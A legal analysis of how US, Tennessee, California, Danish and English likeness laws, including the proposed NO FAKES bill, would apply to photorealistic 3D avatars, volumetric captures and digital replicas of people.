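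The college football cases went further, because nobody had scanned the players. Electronic Arts (EA) built its games around unnamed athletes who matched real ones. Sam Keller, a quarterback, found a virtual player with his jersey number, height, weight, skin tone, hair colour and home state. Ryan Hart, who played for Rutgers, found the same kind of match. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled for the players, each by two votes to one. EA pointed out that users could change the players' looks. The court in Hart's case answered that companies could then copy anyone as long as they let users edit the copy. The dissenting judges wanted to judge each game as a whole, as courts do with a novel that includes a real person.

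EA and a licensing company settled for $40 million. When EA revived the series in 2024, it offered each college player $600 and a copy of the game for permission to use their likeness.

Likeness law does not cover every resemblance. New York's highest court held in 2018 that a video-game avatar can be a "portrait" under the state's privacy law, but rejected Lindsay Lohan's claim because the character she complained about was a generic young woman at the beach and not recognisably her. In 2014 a California judge dismissed a claim by Manuel Noriega, Panama's former dictator, over a minor character in a *Call of Duty* game.

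A photorealistic avatar would probably fail the transformation test more clearly than these game characters did, because its maker aims to reproduce the person unchanged. But a hobbyist who gives a replica away earns nothing from it, and a person with no fame may struggle to show that their likeness had commercial value. The digital replica laws are meant to cover these cases.

### The NO FAKES bill

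The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), bill S. 4591, would give everyone in the country, famous or not, a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and looks. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes it as the fourth version in about three years, and it has a companion bill in the House of Representatives. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports a unanimous vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 18 June 2026. The office lists SAG-AFTRA, Disney, YouTube and OpenAI among the supporters, but not Apple or Meta, which are both developing lifelike avatars for headsets.

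On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The committee's text is still worth reading closely, since a new version would probably start from it.

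### Is a model file a digital replica?

Under the bill, a digital replica is a newly created, highly realistic electronic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It must also be "embodied in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work" or transmission. A rendered video easily meets this requirement, but a splat file might not, because it contains no picture until somebody opens it.

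The bill doesn't define "image" or "audiovisual work", so a court would probably look to copyright law, which defines an audiovisual work as a series of related images meant to be shown on a machine. In the early 1980s, US appeals courts decided that arcade games qualify, even though the program draws the images as it runs and each player sees different ones. By that reasoning, a model file could qualify too.

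The argument gets weaker as the file gets more flexible. A 4D capture replays one fixed performance, much as a film does. A still splat is closer to a statue, and the Copyright Act puts sculptures and models in a separate category that the bill doesn't mention. An avatar that no one has animated yet contains no series of images, although it is the most dangerous of the three. A clause like the one borrowed for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers data that a computer can convert into a picture, would settle the question.

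A 3D-printed figurine made from the same file would fall outside the bill, which covers only electronic representations. The ordinary right of publicity is better suited to figurines. Georgia's highest court applied it in 1982 to plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr.

### A real performance from a new angle

Under the second half of the definition, a digital replica must either show someone in a work in which they "did not actually perform or appear" or change the "fundamental character" of a real performance.

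A dancer who recorded a 4D capture for an exhibition actually performed the dance. If the studio renders it from the ceiling, where there was no camera, the steps are still hers, and the new viewpoint alone probably doesn't alter the character of the dance. In some cases, a new viewpoint could alter the character of a performance. For example, a gymnast filmed for coaching and then shown in close-up from floor level might persuade a court that the result is a different kind of appearance.

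The bill also excludes remixing and remastering when the copyright holder authorises them. The studio usually holds the copyright in a capture, so it could argue that rendering new views is remastering it has authorised. If that argument succeeded, the dancer would have no say under this bill.

Her contract would then matter most. If the studio used the dance to sell beer, the older right of publicity might also help, because it depends on commercial use and not on whether the footage is fake. (The actors who played Norm and Cliff in *Cheers* relied on it in the 1990s against a company that put robots resembling them in airport bars, although the company had a licence from the studio that owned the characters.)

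Passers-by in a scanned street have an even weaker claim, because they were actually there and the bill exempts uses that are "fleeting or negligible".

### An avatar as a product

The bill prohibits not only publishing a replica but also making available to the public a product or service "primarily designed to produce" digital replicas of a specifically identified person without permission. An animatable avatar of one actress fits that description well, since it can only produce pictures of her. Under this clause the file doesn't have to be a replica, as long as the videos people make with it are.

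The bill expressly protects general-purpose tools, such as a website that turns any photo into an avatar, unless their makers promote them for copying particular people. This is sensible because such tools have many other uses, but it leaves the person in the photo to pursue each user.

The bill's words "specifically identified" may leave a loophole. A seller could omit the real name, as users of the 2019 forum for sexual 3D models did, and argue that the product identifies nobody. The better reading is that the words cover any product whose maker had a particular person in mind, whatever the file's label, but the wording permits both readings.

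The minimum damages are also out of proportion. An individual owes $5,000 for each work that embodies an unauthorised replica, or $5,000 for each product. Someone who posts 100 videos rendered from an avatar would therefore owe at least $500,000, while someone who posts the avatar itself, which strangers could use to render thousands of videos, would owe $5,000 unless the victim can prove larger losses or win punitive damages. If the drafters had considered the avatar file, they would probably have set the higher minimum for posting it.

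In either case, the person who posts the replica is liable only if they know that the use is unauthorised or have deliberately avoided finding out. Somebody who reposts an avatar that a marketplace described as licensed may therefore not be liable.

### Virtual rooms, video games and re-uploads

The bill requires websites, apps and virtual reality environments that mainly offer public access to user-uploaded material to name an agent to receive complaints. When a complaint is valid, they must remove the material it identifies as soon as feasible and take down later uploads that match it. A social VR platform seems to be covered, as does a marketplace for 3D models if a model counts as "similar material" to a video or an image.

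The committee then narrowed what counts as an upload. The version introduced in May listed games among its examples. The June version dropped games from the list and excluded anything "embodied in a video game" that a player of that game generated or customised. This is understandable, since games such as basketball simulators have long let players design characters, some of whom will look like stars. But the bill doesn't define a video game, and social VR platforms have a lot in common with one. An operator could argue that its users' avatars are player creations and therefore not uploads.

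The exclusion changes the platform's duties but not the definition of a replica, so a player who publicly wears an unauthorised copy of someone can still be liable. A game company can also be liable once it actually knows about the copy, unless it removes the copy as soon as feasible. The victim therefore loses less protection than it first appears. A plain email might get the avatar removed, although the company has no duty to watch for later uploads.

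That duty is weak for 3D. A service compares new uploads with the reported item's "digital fingerprint", which the bill describes as a label unique to a specific piece of material, such as a cryptographic hash. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove identical copies, someone can evade the check by deleting one Gaussian or moving the camera. Services may use another kind of fingerprint, but it must make a false match practically impossible, which rules out searching for similar faces. A watermark that a developer builds into every view of an avatar might qualify, if courts accept that all those views are one piece of material.

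A right to find out who uploaded the replica may be more useful. With a copy of the complaint and a sworn statement, a victim could have a court clerk order the service to identify the uploader.

### What a licence would have to contain

The bill also sets licensing rules that would affect people who agree to be scanned. A licence for a living adult must be in writing, carry the person's signature, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and last no more than ten years. A child's licence needs court approval, lasts no more than five years and ends when the child turns 18. None of these rules apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas, so film actors would continue under SAG-AFTRA's terms.

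Works made under a licence can stay in use after the licence expires, which is reasonable for a finished film. But the bill doesn't require the studio to delete the avatar, so a working model can remain on its servers for decades after the studio's right to use it ends.

The right would also last for ten years after the person's death and could then be renewed for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, as long as the heirs keep using the likeness in public.

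### State laws already in force

Eight states have passed laws specifically on AI-made replicas, by Byte Back's count. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 has the clause that best fits a 3D file. It lets people sue anyone who distributes "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent. An avatar of a named singer is surely some kind of technology, though no court has yet decided whether a data file counts as a tool. The person only has to be identifiable, so leaving out the name shouldn't help the seller.

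California took a narrower approach. One 2024 law covers replicas of dead celebrities and uses nearly the same definition as the NO FAKES bill, including the requirement that the replica be embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Another makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person, doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing the person. This protects people such as an extra who signs a one-line release in front of a camera rig.

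New York's latest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer". It would not cover a replica, because it defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers can't recognise as any real performer.

The NO FAKES bill would override some state claims about replicas in expressive works, but it would leave in place state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. Byte Back expects Tennessee's act to remain in force for that reason.

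### Denmark's bill

Denmark's proposal avoids the embodiment problem. Nine parties agreed on it in June 2025, and the Danish Ministry of Culture said it aimed to protect against the *sharing* of realistic, digitally generated imitations of people's personal characteristics. The 2025 draft puts this protection in section 73a of the Copyright Act, which covers imitations of a person's looks or voice in any medium, so a file that opens as a recognisable, realistic person should count as one. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation from a European performers' organisation, shows that the section covers all natural persons, including foreigners.

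The draft from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, has a separate section, 65a, for performers who are citizens or residents of the European Economic Area. It protects their performances as well as their looks, so a digital imitation of a comedian's routine could infringe even if the figure performing it had a different face.

The section still leaves gaps for 3D. A faithful 4D capture is arguably a recording rather than an imitation, and the dancer faces the same difficulty in the United States. The draft covers only sharing with the public, so it does not apply to a replica kept at home.

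The remedies in Denmark's draft law suit model files well. According to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, a court could order infringing copies destroyed or handed over to the injured party. This would be mostly symbolic for a video, but for an avatar it could remove the means of making more imitations, at least from the defendant's computer. The firm also notes that the draft has no criminal penalties, so victims would have to bring their own cases.

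Denmark's law has been delayed. The first draft was to take effect on 31 March 2026, and a later one on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, records that the European Commission issued an opinion on the draft in February, under rules that require member states to notify it of such plans. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hopes it will apply from the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) ("Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people"). Stampe told the newspaper that somebody had turned a photo from her profile into a video of her speaking, which is roughly what a one-photo avatar system does.

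### Should a face fall under copyright?

The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz thinks Denmark had the right idea but chose the wrong legal framework. A question to the minister, recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), the papers of the parliament's culture committee, raised his criticism and added that the bill seems paradoxical, because copyright exists to help people share creative work and get paid for it, while the bill is meant to stop sharing.

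The objection matters for scans because, if a likeness works like a copyright, it is natural to license it broadly, for a fee, to whoever asks first, and people short of money are likely to sell the most. Data protection law, by contrast, lets people withdraw consent at any time. A similar objection applies to the NO FAKES bill because it calls the likeness a property right, though it forbids people to sell the right outright during their lifetime and limits how long they can license it.

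The main argument for using copyright is that its enforcement rules already exist. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms responsible for what their users upload, and Denmark would like to use the same approach to get imitations removed quickly. The advantage is smaller for 3D files because the directive's definition of a sharing platform excludes online marketplaces and sites for sharing open-source software, two obvious places to find avatar files. A shop selling 3D models could argue that Article 17 does not apply to it.

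A German-style personality right would avoid the paradox because it would attach to the person, not to a tradable asset. It would need its own rules for platforms.

### Britain's missing right

English law gives people no general right to control their image. When the shop chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photo of Rihanna on it without her permission, she won in 2013, and again on appeal in 2015, but only because buyers might have thought she had endorsed it. This type of claim, called passing off, requires the person to have a reputation that helps to sell things. It might help a footballer whose replica appears in an advert, but not a teacher in the same position.

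Equity, the performers' union, has been campaigning since 2022 for stronger rights against AI copies, under the slogan "Stop AI Stealing the Show". It objects that existing performers' rights cover recordings of a performance but not imitations of the performer. In December 2024 the UK government asked in a public consultation whether the law on digital replicas was good enough and whether Britain should have a personality right. Guernsey, a Crown dependency outside the UK, has let people register image rights since 2012.

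English law and the American NO FAKES bill protect against different uses of a volumetric capture. Dance counts as a performance under the 1988 copyright act, so a studio needs the dancer's consent to record a 4D capture and to copy it, and a view of her dance from a new angle is arguably still a copy of that recording. But if the studio animates an avatar of her with somebody else's movements, she has given no performance, so performers' rights offer her no obvious claim. The NO FAKES bill would cover the avatar but might not cover the new angle.

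### One replica, four uses

If a former colleague makes a non-sexual avatar of a teacher from her staff photo, the laws on intimate images don't apply.

If he keeps the avatar on his laptop, none of these likeness laws applies, because each one requires publication or some commercial use. European data protection law exempts purely personal activity. The teacher would need to show something else, such as harassment, and she probably doesn't know the avatar exists.

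*He posts the file on a free model site, labelled "maths teacher".* Under the NO FAKES bill, she would argue first that the file is a digital replica and, failing that, that it is a product for making them. Both arguments are plausible, but either could fail, especially without her name on the file. Tennessee's act and the Danish draft fit her case better. In Britain she would rely on data protection law, since posting a file for anyone to download doesn't count as household activity, and she could ask for its deletion. Whether the file is also biometric data is a separate question.

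*He renders a video in which she insults her pupils' parents.* This is the easy case for likeness law, because the video would be a digital replica under the American bill and an imitation under the Danish one. If viewers believe it, it may also be defamatory in all these countries. The platform must remove it after a valid complaint. But he can then render the same speech from another angle, and she has to complain again.

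*He wears the avatar in a public virtual room and insults the parents live.* The bill covers transmissions and names virtual reality, so it clearly aims at something like this. Read literally, though, it may not apply, because social VR systems commonly send each user's device the avatar once and then only its movements. The device draws the pictures itself, so no image passes over the network. I doubt that a court would excuse him for that reason, given how courts have treated video games for forty years. The larger problem is that the performance is over before she can complain. Unless someone recorded it, there is nothing left to remove or match. Her best tool is the order that makes the platform name him. If he wears her face on a private call to her bank instead, the public hasn't seen it, and the case is one of fraud.

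| Law | Kept privately | Posted as a file | Rendered and posted as video | Worn live in a public VR room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US right of publicity | No | Mainly if he profits | Mainly if he profits | Mainly if he profits |
| NO FAKES bill | No | Arguable, as a replica or a product | Yes | Probably |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No | Probably, as a tool | Yes | Probably |
| Danish 2025 draft | No | Probably | Yes, unless satire | Probably |
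| English law | No | Data protection | Data protection, perhaps defamation | Perhaps defamation |

### The free-speech objections

Cruz told the Senate that the NO FAKES bill wasn't ready. Raw Story describes concerns that it could cover the AI-made videos that President Trump regularly shares, or jokes by the satirical site The Onion. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that he, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns there. In *Tell Congress*, written for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

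Blackburn answered that the bill targets scams that would be illegal offline. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The text gives them some support, since it exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, except where the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint owes at least $25,000.

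Its procedures favor the complainant more than its exemptions do. To have a video taken down, a person signs a complaint and states in good faith that no exemption applies. To get it restored, the uploader must provide a notarized signature and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform must then wait at least 14 days, which effectively bans a joke about the previous night's debate, and even after that it may choose not to restore the video.

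Platforms also have a financial reason to side with the complainant. A service that reasonably but wrongly believes something isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages. This limit on damages doesn't cover a reasonable but mistaken belief that a video is parody, because a parody made with a realistic avatar is still a digital replica, even though it is exempt. Extending the limit to the exemptions would cost victims little and remove part of the incentive to delete satire.

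The Danish dispute is about the word "misinformation". The 2025 draft protects satire, parody and criticism of those in power, and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill does too, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The think tank Justitia objected to the draft because Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", according to a question put to Folketinget's culture committee. Stampe accepts that drawing the line will be difficult and would leave it to the courts. That is fair to a newspaper with lawyers, but a student who makes one joke video may delete it rather than risk a court case.

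These objections are stronger for a model file than for a video. Anyone can watch a video and judge whether it is a joke, but an avatar of a prime minister on a download site becomes a joke or a fraud only when someone uses it, and a cartoonist and a scammer could use the same file. The NO FAKES exemptions depend on how someone uses a replica, and the committee deleted the word "produced" from several of them. A person who builds an avatar of a politician for satirists to share would therefore have trouble claiming the parody exemption for the file itself, though each parody made with it could qualify.

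One reply is that satirists managed before photorealistic avatars existed and can still use obvious caricatures, which the bill doesn't cover because they aren't highly realistic. That seems right for most political comedy. It is less convincing for a documentary maker who needs a realistic avatar to show a dead dictator giving a speech that survives only as a transcript. The exemption would cover such a film if it weren't presented as real footage, but the avatar's supplier would depend on a court extending the same protection to them.
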